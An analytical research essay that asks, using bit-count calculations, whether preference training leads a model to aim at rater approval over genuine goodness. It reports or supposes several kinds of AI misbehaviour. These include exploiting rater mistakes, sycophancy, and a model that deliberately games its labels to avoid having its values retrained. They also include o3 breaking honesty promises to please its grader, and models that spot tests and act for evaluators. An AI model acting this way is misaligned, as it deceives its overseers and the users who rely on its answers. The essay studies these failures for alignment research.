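A prior can penalise computation as well as length by adding bits for each step. Christiano and colleagues ask whether this would favour translation. To answer even one question, a simulator has to run inference through a person's whole Bayes net, while a translator can look up a few variables. Their earlier counterexample seems at first to apply here too. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, looking up an answer could mean consulting a great many of them, while the computation needed to simulate a person stays fixed.

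That cost stays fixed only if exact inference in the human model is feasible, and people face many problems they cannot solve exactly. A simulator that does its best on those problems gets better answers the more it computes, but a translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the computation this saves may grow as the AI does, which would give translation a lasting advantage.

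They caution, though, that the advantage appears only if the training questions are hard in the right way. An encrypted message would defeat both reporters and so favour neither. If ordinary human inference is enough for a perfect score, extra inference doesn't improve it. Translation would also have to save more time than any other shortcut available to the simulator. They leave open whether such a dataset can be built, but find this approach more promising than penalising complexity alone.

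Eliciting Latent Knowledge also considers penalising a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it waits for. A truthful reporter could answer as soon as the predictor had worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while a simulator would have to wait for the whole video. But suppose the thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal anything. The predictor could then work out what a viewer will believe before it works out whether the diamond is stolen. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either one would wrongly declare the diamond safe if the thief went on to steal it.

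In preference training, whether approval or goodness takes more computation depends on the comparison. A model can predict that a hurried rater will pick Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu just by noticing that this answer sounds more confident, but it has to recall the capital to prefer Port Vila. When the rater knows the answer, a model aiming at approval has to recall the capital and also judge that the rater knows it. A penalty on computation would therefore narrow the gap between the two targets on some pairs and widen it on others, and the overall effect would depend on how often raters rely on shortcuts.

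### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The English rule "Raters prefer the more confident answer when they do not know the facts" has 71 characters, so it takes 568 bits at eight bits per character. It is this short because English already has words for raters, confidence and knowledge. In a language without those words, the description would also have to include their definitions. In a language with a single symbol for the whole rule, it might take only one bit.

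The standard formal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing described. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, the number of bits needed to describe one language in the other. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and for any hypothesis, someone could contrive a language in which its shortest description is "0".

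If the constant is $c$ bits, each target's cost can move by up to $c$, and the gap between them by up to $2c$. A constant of 30 bits could therefore reverse the sign of a 50-bit gap. Such constants could decide the answer here, though people who compare programs in the abstract often ignore them.

Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to carry out an algorithm, rather than assume it is an objective property that every measure tracks. He chooses parameters because they are a resource that training actually has to allocate. On that view, simplicity depends on what a particular pretrained network makes easy to express. The sign of the gap could therefore differ between models, according to what text they learned from and how they organised it.

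### Whether simplicity can separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns an observer who tries to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person with a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is a policy $\pi$, so

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly, so more observation cannot help. Many pairs of planner and reward produce this policy, and the question is whether preferring the simplest pair would identify the right one.

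They show that it need not, by constructing three absurd explanations that fit perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and her planner carries out $\pi$ regardless.
- She wants only to do whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and pursues this with perfect rationality.
- She wants to avoid doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and is so perfectly irrational that she does it anyway.

Running the planner of the simplest pair that fits on its reward gives $\pi$, and a few short instructions turn $\pi$ into any of the three explanations. In a language that expresses those instructions briefly, each explanation is at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair. Reversing both parts of the true explanation gives another pair of nearly the same length, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants.

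Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible explanation is much *more* complex than the simplest one. They point to the detail it must contain, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that long efforts have produced no simple method for telling values from biases. A critic objected that an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest one available. The critic also argued that the same reasoning would discredit simplicity in physics, where one could posit an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. One of the two researchers replied that a couple of extra bits would rule out the absurd pairs, but that others almost as absurd would take their place.

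For preference training, the raters' choices correspond to $\pi$. Writing $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity, the construction relies on the fact that

$$K(\pi) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

A target that predicts raters' choices therefore never has a much larger prior penalty than one that spells out both their values and all their biases. But the goodness target corresponds to $R$ combined with a slip rate, without the biases spelled out, and the penalty for $R$ alone could be either smaller or larger than the penalty for $\pi$. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the goodness target or the target that predicts raters' choices has the larger penalty.

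Systematic errors count against goodness because a slip rate assumes that the planner chooses what is better except when it slips at random. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because behaviour alone cannot establish them, and note that repeated mistakes throw off an inference that relies on this one. The assumption does exclude reversed values. A model that aimed at the *worse* response would mispredict most of the labels, and the assumption rules out the perfectly irrational planner that would make its predictions fit.

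A pretrained model also has information that their observer lacks. It can learn the capital of Vanuatu from maps and encyclopaedias without inferring anything from raters' choices. It can therefore learn what makes a factual answer good independently of raters, but less so for questions of tone or taste, where "better" depends more on how people react.

### When the gap is zero or negative

If the gap is zero or negative, approval can match or beat goodness without any systematic errors, even with flawless labels on agreed pairs. Christiano and colleagues similarly warn that naive training could produce a human simulator even from perfect data, whereas with a prior that favoured the translator, training would withstand a few errors.

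Overcoming a negative gap again takes conflict pairs with *correct* labels, for example from people who check facts that ordinary raters would miss. The table below uses the 50-bit bound on pointers and the 13-bit difference from the imaginary database. It keeps the earlier slip rates, so 75% (noisy raters) or 99% (consistent raters) of the labels on conflict pairs follow the target that the prior favours less.

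| Cost gap | Odds before training | Labels needed on conflict pairs | Pairs to break even, noisy | Pairs to break even, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | About $10^{15}$ to 1 for goodness | Mostly systematic errors | 63 | 8 |
| 13 bits | 8,192 to 1 for goodness | Mostly systematic errors | 16 | 2 |
| 0 bits | Even | None | 0 | 0 |
| −13 bits | 8,192 to 1 for approval | Mostly correct | 16 | 2 |
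| −50 bits | About $10^{15}$ to 1 for approval | Mostly correct | 63 | 8 |

If a pretrained model represents both approval and goodness, and pointing to either takes as few bits as Carlsmith estimates, a few dozen labels can outweigh the prior in either direction. How raters label the conflict pairs would then matter far more than which target is simpler. A gap of 1,000 bits or more is plausible mainly when a model has to build much of one concept during preference training, or needs a lot of extra machinery to act on it.

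## How the balance shifts as the dataset grows

Developers keep collecting comparisons, and raters who trust confident answers this month will probably still trust them next month. The number of comparisons in which approval and goodness favour different answers therefore grows with the data. The difference in how hard the two are to learn stays the same, because it depends on what the pretrained model represented before it saw any labels.

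Let $\rho$ be the share of comparisons that are conflict pairs. A dataset of $n$ comparisons then contains $\rho n$ of them, and the expected log-odds of approval over goodness are

$$-\Delta + \rho n\,(2q-1)\,w$$

This is a straight line in $n$ that starts at $-\Delta$ and rises as long as raters follow approval on more than half of the conflict pairs. It crosses zero when $n$ equals the break-even count divided by $\rho$. With a gap of 1,000 bits, noisy raters and 1% conflict pairs, every 10,000 comparisons shift the balance about 79 bits toward approval. Goodness is 604 bits ahead at 50,000 comparisons, the two are level at about 126,000, and approval is 585 bits ahead at 200,000.

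The table gives the dataset size at which approval overtakes goodness, using the slip rates of the earlier examples:

| Cost gap | Noisy raters, 0.1% conflict pairs | Noisy raters, 1% | Consistent raters, 0.1% | Consistent raters, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 63,000 | 6,300 | 7,700 | 770 |
| 1,000 bits | 1.26 million | 126,000 | 154,000 | 15,400 |
| 10,000 bits | 12.6 million | 1.26 million | 1.54 million | 154,000 |

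Improving the raters over time delays the crossover but may not prevent it. Suppose conflict pairs make up 1% of the first 10,000 comparisons, and developers halve that share each time they quadruple the dataset. The number of conflict pairs still doubles each time, and approval catches up at about 1.6 million comparisons in the 1,000-bit noisy case. Goodness stays ahead indefinitely only if the share falls at least as fast as the dataset grows.

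### Why the best predictor models the rater

In Yudkowsky's strawberry example, each label is the last link in a chain of causes. A farm grows the strawberry, one person puts it on the pedestal, and another, the rater, looks at it, makes her judgement and presses the button. A concept late in the chain, such as "whatever makes her think it is a strawberry", already reflects the earlier links, since real strawberries are usually what make her think so. A concept early in the chain cannot reflect anything that goes wrong later. Yudkowsky therefore argues that an AI that understands the whole chain can always predict the button presses at least as well from the late concept, and better whenever the rater errs in a regular way.

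In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky applies this to human feedback. He argues that the best explanation of people's ratings is a psychological one that predicts their mistakes, and that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill them. His point about prediction is hard to dispute and doesn't depend on that forecast. In the formula, it means that $q$ is above one half. But it doesn't determine how much data it takes for training to favour approval, which could be 770 comparisons or 12.6 million.

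Christiano and colleagues suggest that by the "best possible" predictor Yudkowsky may mean the one that would do best if the data continued, rather than just the one that best fits the training data, because he expects sophisticated systems to converge on it anyway. A model that already knew a lot about how people misjudge things might then favour approval over goodness early, since its cost gap would start small or negative.

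Yudkowsky expects the problem to appear only once the AI understands the rater. An AI that learned about strawberries first and about human psychology later could behave well throughout development and go wrong afterwards. Pretrained language models know a good deal about people, so they probably have at least some of this understanding.

The number of conflict pairs also depends on what the model knows about the subject. A model that believes Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu will pick it whether it aims at approval or at goodness, so the comparison is not yet a conflict pair for that model. Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 comparisons in which a typical rater would mistakenly prefer the wrong answer. A model that knows the right answer to 40% of them has 800 conflict pairs, below the noisy break-even count of 1,262 for a 1,000-bit gap. A successor that knows 80% has 1,600, which is above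 that count, so the same labels can favour goodness in the first model and approval in its successor.

Yudkowsky does not think the problem is hopeless. One possible fix is to make the algorithm keep everything it infers about the rater in one part of its causal model, separate from its concept of a strawberry. Another is to stop the strawberry concept from growing more complex once the AI has learned it well enough. In the formula, such rules would increase the penalty on approval. But the strawberry concept could still come to include a model of the rater, represented as a very complicated property of the strawberry, because that would predict the labels better.

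### The window for noisy data

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers whether poor data could keep a learner from modelling its raters. He imagines labels so noisy that they are consistent with both human values and the process that produced them. A learner with access to a pretrained model could score well by using that model's concept of human values, and might never discover that modelling the raters would score better. The labels would have to be good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal how people produced them, and Wentworth warns that this window "may not even exist".

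The message-length calculation can give both edges of the window rough numbers. At the lower edge, goodness has to beat the hypothesis that raters choose at random, which costs one bit per label. At the upper edge, approval overtakes goodness. Suppose that pointing to goodness takes 25 bits and pointing to approval takes 50, both within Carlsmith's range. The table lets each target use its best-fitting slip rate, which matters here because conflict pairs make up as much as a tenth of the data:

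| Share of conflict pairs | Window with noisy raters | Window with consistent raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 133 to 31,600 comparisons | 27 to 3,890 |
| 1% | 138 to 3,190 | 29 to 420 |
| 10% | 211 to 357 | 49 to 61 |

In the last row, the window has nearly closed. With consistent raters, it would close completely if approval took only 13 bits more than goodness instead of 25, because approval would overtake goodness after about 31 comparisons, before goodness had beaten guessing. These lower edges are also underestimates, because goodness has to beat many rivals that do better than random choice, such as a preference for longer answers.

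Random noise widens the window, as Wentworth's argument requires, but not by much. With 1% conflict pairs, the upper edge is about 14 times the lower edge when raters are consistent and 23 times when they are noisy. Cutting the conflict pairs to 0.1% raises those ratios to about 140 and 240. So "noisy" data help mainly if they contain few systematic errors, and ordinary human ratings may well contain plenty of both random noise and systematic errors.

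Wentworth thinks that most objectives people train on would miss the window, because even a little data would separate them from real human values. Part of his hope is that developers will try various objectives and keep the AIs that seem to do what people want. His main worry about this is deception, including the unintentional kind, where developers end up selecting systems that only look right. Each decision to keep or discard a system is a human judgement, so it can add to the evidence for approval wherever developers misjudge predictably.

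### How large a margin of error

In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues say that getting an honest reporter "in some sense" requires zero systematic error, since a human simulator could copy any such error and achieve a lower loss. But if the prior favours honesty, training can still produce an honest reporter despite a few errors, and they call this allowance the "margin of error".

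By their figures, a learner that needs only 10,000 examples to become honest can tolerate error rates significantly below 1 in 10,000. If developers want a billion examples, they might need an error rate of $10^{-9}$. In both cases, the stated rate would produce an average of one error in the whole dataset, so the dataset would need to be almost free of errors. A set of 10,000 examples would have no errors only 37% of the time at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 90% of the time at 1 in 100,000.

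A large cost gap would allow many more errors. The table compares the rates for a gap of 1,000 bits:

| Dataset | Rate in the ELK appendix | Break-even rate, noisy raters | Break-even rate, consistent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples | Well below 1 in 10,000 | 947 in 10,000 | 152 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion examples | About 1 in a billion | 947 in a billion | 152 in a billion |

The comparison slightly understates the appendix's case, because labellers careful enough to make one mistake in a billion would also make very few random slips, so each mistake would count for more. With a slip rate of $10^{-9}$, one conflict label is worth about 30 bits, so a gap of 1,000 bits would survive 33 errors, a gap of 50 bits would survive one, and a gap of 13 bits would survive none. Requiring a flawless dataset is therefore about right if the two targets differ only by a short pointer, but much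 too strict if approval takes 1,000 bits more. Christiano and colleagues offer their figures as examples and leave the actual margin to be worked out.

Their first example also suggests reducing the chances for error by using a learner that needs less data. They caution that the method of speeding up learning must not itself favour the human simulator, as reusing the predictor's machinery could. They also expect the hardest cases to be those with a complex honest reporter, which may take a lot of data to learn even with an efficient learner.

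Another remedy, proposed in the appendix, is to penalise an answer only if a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative. A rater who was unsure about Vanuatu would then express no preference, and the conflict pair would disappear. An AI critic could help by pointing out how a confident judgement might be wrong.

Abstaining would remove many systematic errors, but each remaining one would carry more weight. Suppose it removes 90% of the conflict pairs and cuts the slip rate on the rest from 25% to 1%. Without abstaining, a thousand conflict pairs supply 792 bits of evidence for approval. The remaining hundred supply 650 bits, only 18% less, provided that raters consistently get them wrong. The critic therefore matters most on questions where people are confident and wrong.

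In the appendix, Christiano and colleagues also suggest finding the harmful labels and either discarding them or checking them more carefully. Looking for surprising labels would not work well with noisy raters, because a million comparisons at the 1,000-bit break-even point would contain about 250,000 random errors alongside the 947 systematic ones. They instead propose that developers set aside some situations in which they know that the honest reporter and the simulator disagree, then use the gradients of the loss to estimate which training examples most affect the model's answers there. Random errors should have little consistent effect on those answers, but systematic errors should push them towards the simulator's. The method requires developers to know of some such situations already, and it may miss kinds of error they haven't thought of.

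Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about cleaning data than about correcting a prior that favours the simulator, so they work on the prior first. They describe Yudkowsky's greater focus on data quality as a different prediction about which part of the problem is most productive to tackle first. The formula gives some support to working on the prior first when the cost gap is zero or negative, because removing errors would not be enough to put goodness ahead. If the gap is large and positive, data quality determines the outcome.

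### From higher reward to a learned target

So far the calculation has assumed that the model learns the better-supported target. Eli Tyre and Wentworth examine that assumption in their 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Wentworth expects selection to favour ratings unless the raters know everything.

Tyre restates this argument in nearly the same form as the sum above. If no reward favours a plain reading of the example over the rating process, then the rating process should entirely shape the AI's motives as the dataset grows without bound. With noisy raters, some labels do favour the plain reading, but the total evidence for the rating process still rises. Tyre accepts much of the argument but remains unconvinced by its conclusion about motives.

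One reason is a scenario that Tyre calls bizarre. Suppose not hurting people became an AI's aim first, as Tyre thinks it could. Once the AI understood how people rate it, it could predict the raters' mistakes and go along with them so that training would leave its values alone. It would pick Luganville on the conflict pair and fit the labels as well as an AI that wanted approval. The scenario may be unlikely, but it shows a limit of the calculation, because labels can only test which response a model produces, and more than one motive can produce the same response.

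The two also disagree about how far an AI's motives will generalise. Tyre would like an AI to get from "stabbing people is bad" to respect for people's bodies, but not to a theory of who gave the ratings and why. An AI that generalised less would miss new ways of causing harm, and one that generalised further would aim at the ratings. Wentworth expects a truly general AI to work mostly by planning towards internal concepts and to rely less on a collection of learned inhibitions. Tyre doubts this because GPT-4 seemed fairly general but was probably closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb.

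Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objects to inferring an AI's motives from what it was rewarded for. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An AI that earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin gets better at noticing and picking up rubbish, but it need not come to value reward. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people generally don't make fitness their goal.

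Yudkowsky makes the same point about evolution in item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, saying that training hard on an exact loss function does not make an AI pursue that function. So although item 20 identifies the best predictor of human ratings and describes what would happen if an AI maximised those ratings, it does not establish that training would produce such an AI.

Turner's example of the red object depends on the object and the goal always appearing together. If someone moved the object away from the goal in 1% of the trials, reward would begin to favour one over the other. Conflict pairs separate approval from goodness in the same way, so the objection does not cancel the evidence they provide, though it makes that evidence harder to interpret. When a rater picks Luganville, training strengthens whatever made that answer likely, which could be a judgement about the rater or a habit of sounding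 sure. Conflict pairs are therefore clearer evidence against pure goodness than for approval.

Turner's objection is also limited to AIs that value the reward signal itself. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner explains that it was never about "specification gaming", in which an AI finds an unintended way to do well at a task, such as writing the expected test results into its code. A model can tell raters what they like to hear without caring about the signal or trying to tamper with it, so the objection does not rule out the approval target. Turner has since become less sceptical about reward-seeking too, because language models already know the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen reasoning that uses it. Training could presumably also strengthen reasoning that uses what they know about raters.

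*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test for such motives. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers separate these explanations by training the model on synthetic documents that lead it to believe the grader wants one thing and users want another. If the model then does what the grader supposedly wants, a wish to serve users cannot explain its choice. The method is not specific to reward-seeking, so researchers could in principle adapt it to test whether a model aims at what raters prefer or at what is better.

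The amount of data needed may grow differently in reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward. In that model, more diverse training can offset a lower prior probability of such reasoning, much as more conflict pairs can offset a larger handicap for approval in the Bayesian formula. But the boundary in the toy model is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each halving of the prior multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor, whereas in the Bayesian formula each halving adds a fixed number of conflict pairs. If that factor were two, a 10-bit handicap would require about 1,000 times as much diversity, compared with 13 more conflict pairs from noisy raters under the formula. The two results do not contradict each other, because diversity and conflict pairs are different quantities, but a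 large handicap would protect goodness far better under the toy model's rule than the formula implies.

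## Goodness with corrections for particular biases

Corrected goodness is the goodness target plus separate rules for particular biases, such as "longer wins" or "agreement wins". For example, a model could aim at the better response but lean slightly towards long ones. It would then predict the rater errors that come from a taste for length without modelling the raters. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training favours, suggests something similar, in which a weaker collection of unintended motives fills the gaps where the intended ones score badly. Approval could beat plain goodness and still lose to corrected goodness.

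### When a rule is worth adding

A rule makes the target longer to describe and the labels shorter. Suppose each conflict pair belongs to one kind of error, with $k_j$ pairs of kind $j$, and let $c_j$ be the cost of a rule that predicts that kind. Each pair supplies $(2q-1)\,w$ bits on average, as before, so the rule is worth adding when

$$E_j = k_j\,(2q-1)\,w > c_j$$

With noisy raters, each conflict pair supplies about 0.79 bits, so a 60-bit rule needs at least 76 pairs of its kind. Ten pairs are enough if the raters are consistent.

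Sixty bits is an illustrative figure. Carlsmith estimates that picking out a concept the model already represents should take no more than 50 bits on average. Ten more bits would allow 1,024 settings for the size of the bonus. Many of the relevant features are very simple. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style biases by counting, for example, characters, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. Agreement is harder to detect because the model has to infer what the user believes, but a pretrained model can probably do that already.

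The condition assumes that a rule changes the prediction only where raters err. A crude version of "longer wins" would also override goodness in some agreed pairs, where raters chose the shorter answer because it was better. Each of those errors cancels the gain from one conflict pair, so a rule that gets 300 conflict pairs right and 230 agreed pairs wrong is not worth 60 bits. Length is an awkward case because longer answers often do contain more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

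### Five kinds of error or forty

In the noisy-rater example, there are 1,500 conflict pairs, and the approval target takes 1,000 more bits to describe than goodness. The pairs provide about 1,189 bits of evidence for approval over plain goodness, so approval leads by 189 bits. If the errors come in five equally common kinds, five correction rules predict all of them and take 300 bits to describe. Corrected goodness then leads plain goodness by 889 bits, compared with approval's 189. If the errors come in forty equally common kinds, each rule still takes 60 bits but gains only about 30, so adding rules doesn't help and approval wins.

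| Kinds of error | Evidence per kind | Cost of a rule for every kind | Corrected goodness's lead over plain goodness | Approval's lead over plain goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 238 bits | 300 bits | 889 bits | 189 bits |
| 10 | 119 bits | 600 bits | 589 bits | 189 bits |
| 15 | 79 bits | 900 bits | 289 bits | 189 bits |
| 20 | 59 bits | 1,200 bits | None, as no rule is worth adding | 189 bits |
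| 40 | 30 bits | 2,400 bits | None, as no rule is worth adding | 189 bits |

The lead of corrected goodness over approval, in bits, is

$$\Delta - \sum_j \min(c_j, E_j)$$

A rule for one kind of error takes $c_j$ bits, and leaving those errors unexplained forgoes $E_j$ bits. Corrected goodness includes the rule only where it is worth adding, so each kind of error favours approval by at most $c_j$ bits. With 60-bit rules and a 1,000-bit gap, training favours approval only if there are at least 17 kinds of error, even if raters make a million errors of the first 16 kinds.

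The variety of rater errors matters because one model of the rater can explain many kinds of error. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a related argument that an AI with piecemeal motives does worse in situations for which it has not yet developed a motive. Each new kind of situation in training therefore strengthens more general motives. But the essay calls it highly plausible that training offers only a few kinds of incentive, in which case one motive for each could be enough.

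All this depends on approval taking many bits to specify. If both targets are short pointers and approval is only 50 bits longer than goodness, a single 60-bit correction rule exceeds that difference, so training never favours corrected goodness.

The example also treats approval as equally hard to learn however many kinds of error there are. That is reasonable if the pretrained model can already predict how people misjudge things. If it had to learn each bias from the labels, approval would become harder to learn with each added kind of error and could lose its advantage. A commenter on *Physics of RL* similarly suggested that if reward-seeking depends on separate skills in each environment, improving those skills may be a better use of the model's capacity than adding reward-seeking on top.

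### Rare errors in a growing dataset

Raters probably make a few kinds of error often and many kinds rarely. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,500 conflict pairs come from five common biases and the other 500 are spread evenly over fifty rare ones. Corrected goodness then adds five rules and leads approval by 304 bits.

If the dataset doubles, each rare bias still supplies only 16 bits, too few to justify a rule. But together the rare biases supply 792 bits, and approval leads corrected goodness by 92 bits. Approval overtakes corrected goodness at about 2,650 conflict pairs, roughly twice the 1,262 it needed to overtake plain goodness.

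This changes which errors are worth removing. In the doubled dataset, halving the 2,000 common errors would leave approval ahead of corrected goodness by the same 92 bits, because each common bias would still cause enough errors to justify its rule. Removing 250 of the 1,000 rare errors would put corrected goodness 106 bits ahead. Developers who concentrate on the best-known biases could therefore make their labels much more accurate without reducing approval's lead.

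### How the candidates differ outside training

A model with corrected goodness and a model that aims at approval may be hard to tell apart on questions like those in the training data. On new questions, the model with corrected goodness keeps its habits, so its answers may be wordy or flattering, but they are otherwise as good as it can make them. The model that aims at approval also takes advantage of mistakes that raters never had the chance to make in training. Asked for financial advice, the first model might write a long and deferential case for a sensible fund, while the second might recommend the Ponzi scheme in Cotra's example.

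Aiming at approval is sometimes better. If a model knows that its rater is an expert on the Pacific, aiming at approval leads it to name Port Vila as the capital of Vanuatu, while a model with a large enough bonus for confidence might still name Luganville. But developers can check for a habit they know about much more easily than for mistakes they would make themselves. For instance, they can measure the length of answers.

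Removing a known habit can be difficult when biases overlap. Suppose length and confidence each predict 300 errors, and 240 of these errors are the same. Once the model has a rule for length, a rule for confidence would explain only 60 more errors, worth 48 bits, so it isn't worth adding. If developers suppress the length rule without changing the labels, all 300 confidence errors are unexplained again. Explaining them is worth 238 bits, so the confidence rule is now worth adding. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards correlated ones in this way, and identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be correlated with length.

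### When the rules add up to a model of the rater

One objection is that a long enough list of rules *is* a model of the rater. Many biases may share a cause, such as raters judging an answer by its visible features when they cannot check its content. Stating that cause once could make the individual rules shorter. If stating it takes 300 bits and each rule then takes ten bits instead of 60, the total for five kinds of error is 350 bits, slightly more than the 300 for five separate rules. For forty kinds it is 700 bits, which is 300 fewer than approval needs, so this intermediate hypothesis would be shorter than both approval and goodness with separate rules.

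The objection is right that there is no sharp boundary, and the forty-kinds example overstates how easily training comes to favour approval. But the hypotheses still differ in whether they predict kinds of error that never appeared in training. The general statement about visible features predicts, for example, that raters will be impressed by citations they don't open, while a bonus for length predicts no new kinds of error. The more new kinds of error a set of rules predicts, the more a model that follows it will behave like one that aims at approval.

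### A learner with a single scale

Corrected goodness is available only to a learner that can represent goodness and a bias separately. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse one that cannot. At each step it either agrees with a mistaken user or gives an honest correction, and a rater approves or disapproves. The true chance of approval is $p_S$ for agreeing and $p_H$ for honesty. The learner assumes that these are two ends of one scale, so that if agreeing earns approval with probability $\theta$, honesty earns it with probability $1-\theta$. If it agrees a share $\pi$ of the time, the value that best fits what it observes is

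$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

and it prefers to agree whenever $\theta^*$ is above one half.

Suppose raters approve of 80% of honest answers and 60% of sycophantic ones. A learner that tracked the two separately would choose honesty, but the single-scale learner may not. If it always agrees, it gets 60% approval, estimates that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it is always honest, it gets 80% approval and stays honest. The threshold is 75% agreement, above which the learner moves towards always agreeing.

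Honesty is the only stable outcome for this learner when $p_H$ is above one half and $p_S$ is below it. For a learner with an accurate model, $p_H > p_S$ is enough. If both probabilities are below one half, the single-scale learner never settles, because whatever it is doing looks worse than the alternative.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families by varying the two probabilities over a grid. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and each model saw only its ten most recent choices and their outcomes in its prompt. The models were reliably honest in the predicted region. Where both probabilities were high, results varied widely between runs, and some models became stuck in sycophancy. The experiments show that models can behave like the single-scale learner when they learn from a short history, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when training changes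 the models' parameters.

The trap also depends on raters judging one response at a time. If a rater compares the sycophantic answer with the honest one, the two probabilities must add up to 1. The formula then gives $\theta^* = p_S$ whatever the learner has been doing, and the learner favours honesty whenever raters do. The trap might return in reinforcement learning, where each response receives its own score.

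### Telling corrected goodness from approval in a trained model

Changing what the model believes about its raters would help distinguish the two candidates, whereas more labels of the same kinds would not, because both candidates predict them. If the model learns that raters now dislike long answers, it should become more concise if it aims at approval, but not if it has a fixed bonus for length. A new kind of rater error would be an even better test, because corrected goodness has no rule for it.

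*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* used synthetic documents to run a test of this form on a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training. One copy believed that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. This copy broke an explicit promise of honesty in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time. A copy with the reverse beliefs did so 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A fixed rule such as "finish the task" would have produced similar rates in both copies, so the late checkpoint's choice depended heavily on what it believed about its grader.

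The researchers also checked the method on three versions of another model, one trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

The o3 result may not apply widely. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt published in December 2026, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also treats reward-seeking as something that can vary with context, so a model might follow its grader when programming and rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in conversation. Some models recognised the setup as a test and sided with users because they thought evaluators wanted that. A model that aims at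 approval could do the same and be mistaken for one with corrected goodness.

A small experiment by Harris and colleagues illustrates the two patterns for sycophancy. They rewarded a model for judging whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right, but also gave it some reward for agreeing with wrong answers, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Some runs included a label that accurately described the evaluator, and others had the labels shuffled. They then tested the models with a label describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a case left out of training. Models trained with accurate labels wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.6% for the shuffled group, which agreed at a high rate whatever the label. The shuffled group's behaviour is consistent with a fixed rule, but the original model was already just as sycophantic. Three of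 the nine runs with accurate labels failed to follow them. With accurate labels, models could also earn more reward by paying attention to the evaluator, so the experiment does not show that ordinary preference training teaches them to do so.

Evidence could also come from inside the model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that removing an internal signal for length from reward models corrected their length bias on mathematics questions without reducing their baseline accuracy. That fits a separate rule for length, but a model of the rater would also need to represent length, so the result does not distinguish the two. Finding a single component whose removal reduced many unrelated errors would be stronger evidence for approval.

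In some reward models, developers can read the rules directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward from named features of a response, each with its own fitted weight. The preferences came from a language model following Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The paper also fits a version in which undesirable features cannot have positive weights. Limiting the reward to listed features more or less rules out approval, because biases that depend on anything else are harder to learn. An ordinary network has no such list, and any rules it has are unlabelled.

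## Whether neural networks trade simplicity against fit

The break-even formula assumes that a learner accepts one bit of extra complexity in exchange for one bit of better fit. Networks, however, learn by gradient descent, which never measures description length. Each step uses a small batch of examples to compute how a slight change to each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters to lower it. Gradient descent could still behave roughly like a Bayesian learner, but the clearest tests of this use networks trained directly on labels, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

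### Simplicity before training

A network can favour simple functions before it has seen any data. If someone sets all its parameters at random, it computes some function, meaning a particular output for each input. Many different settings give the same function, so some functions come up far more often than others. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found in 2018 that the frequent ones are simple. The probability of a function $f$, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), falls exponentially with its complexity:

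$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $K(f)$ estimates complexity from how much a compression algorithm can shorten the list of the function's outputs. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the prior probability, which is the rate the break-even formula uses.

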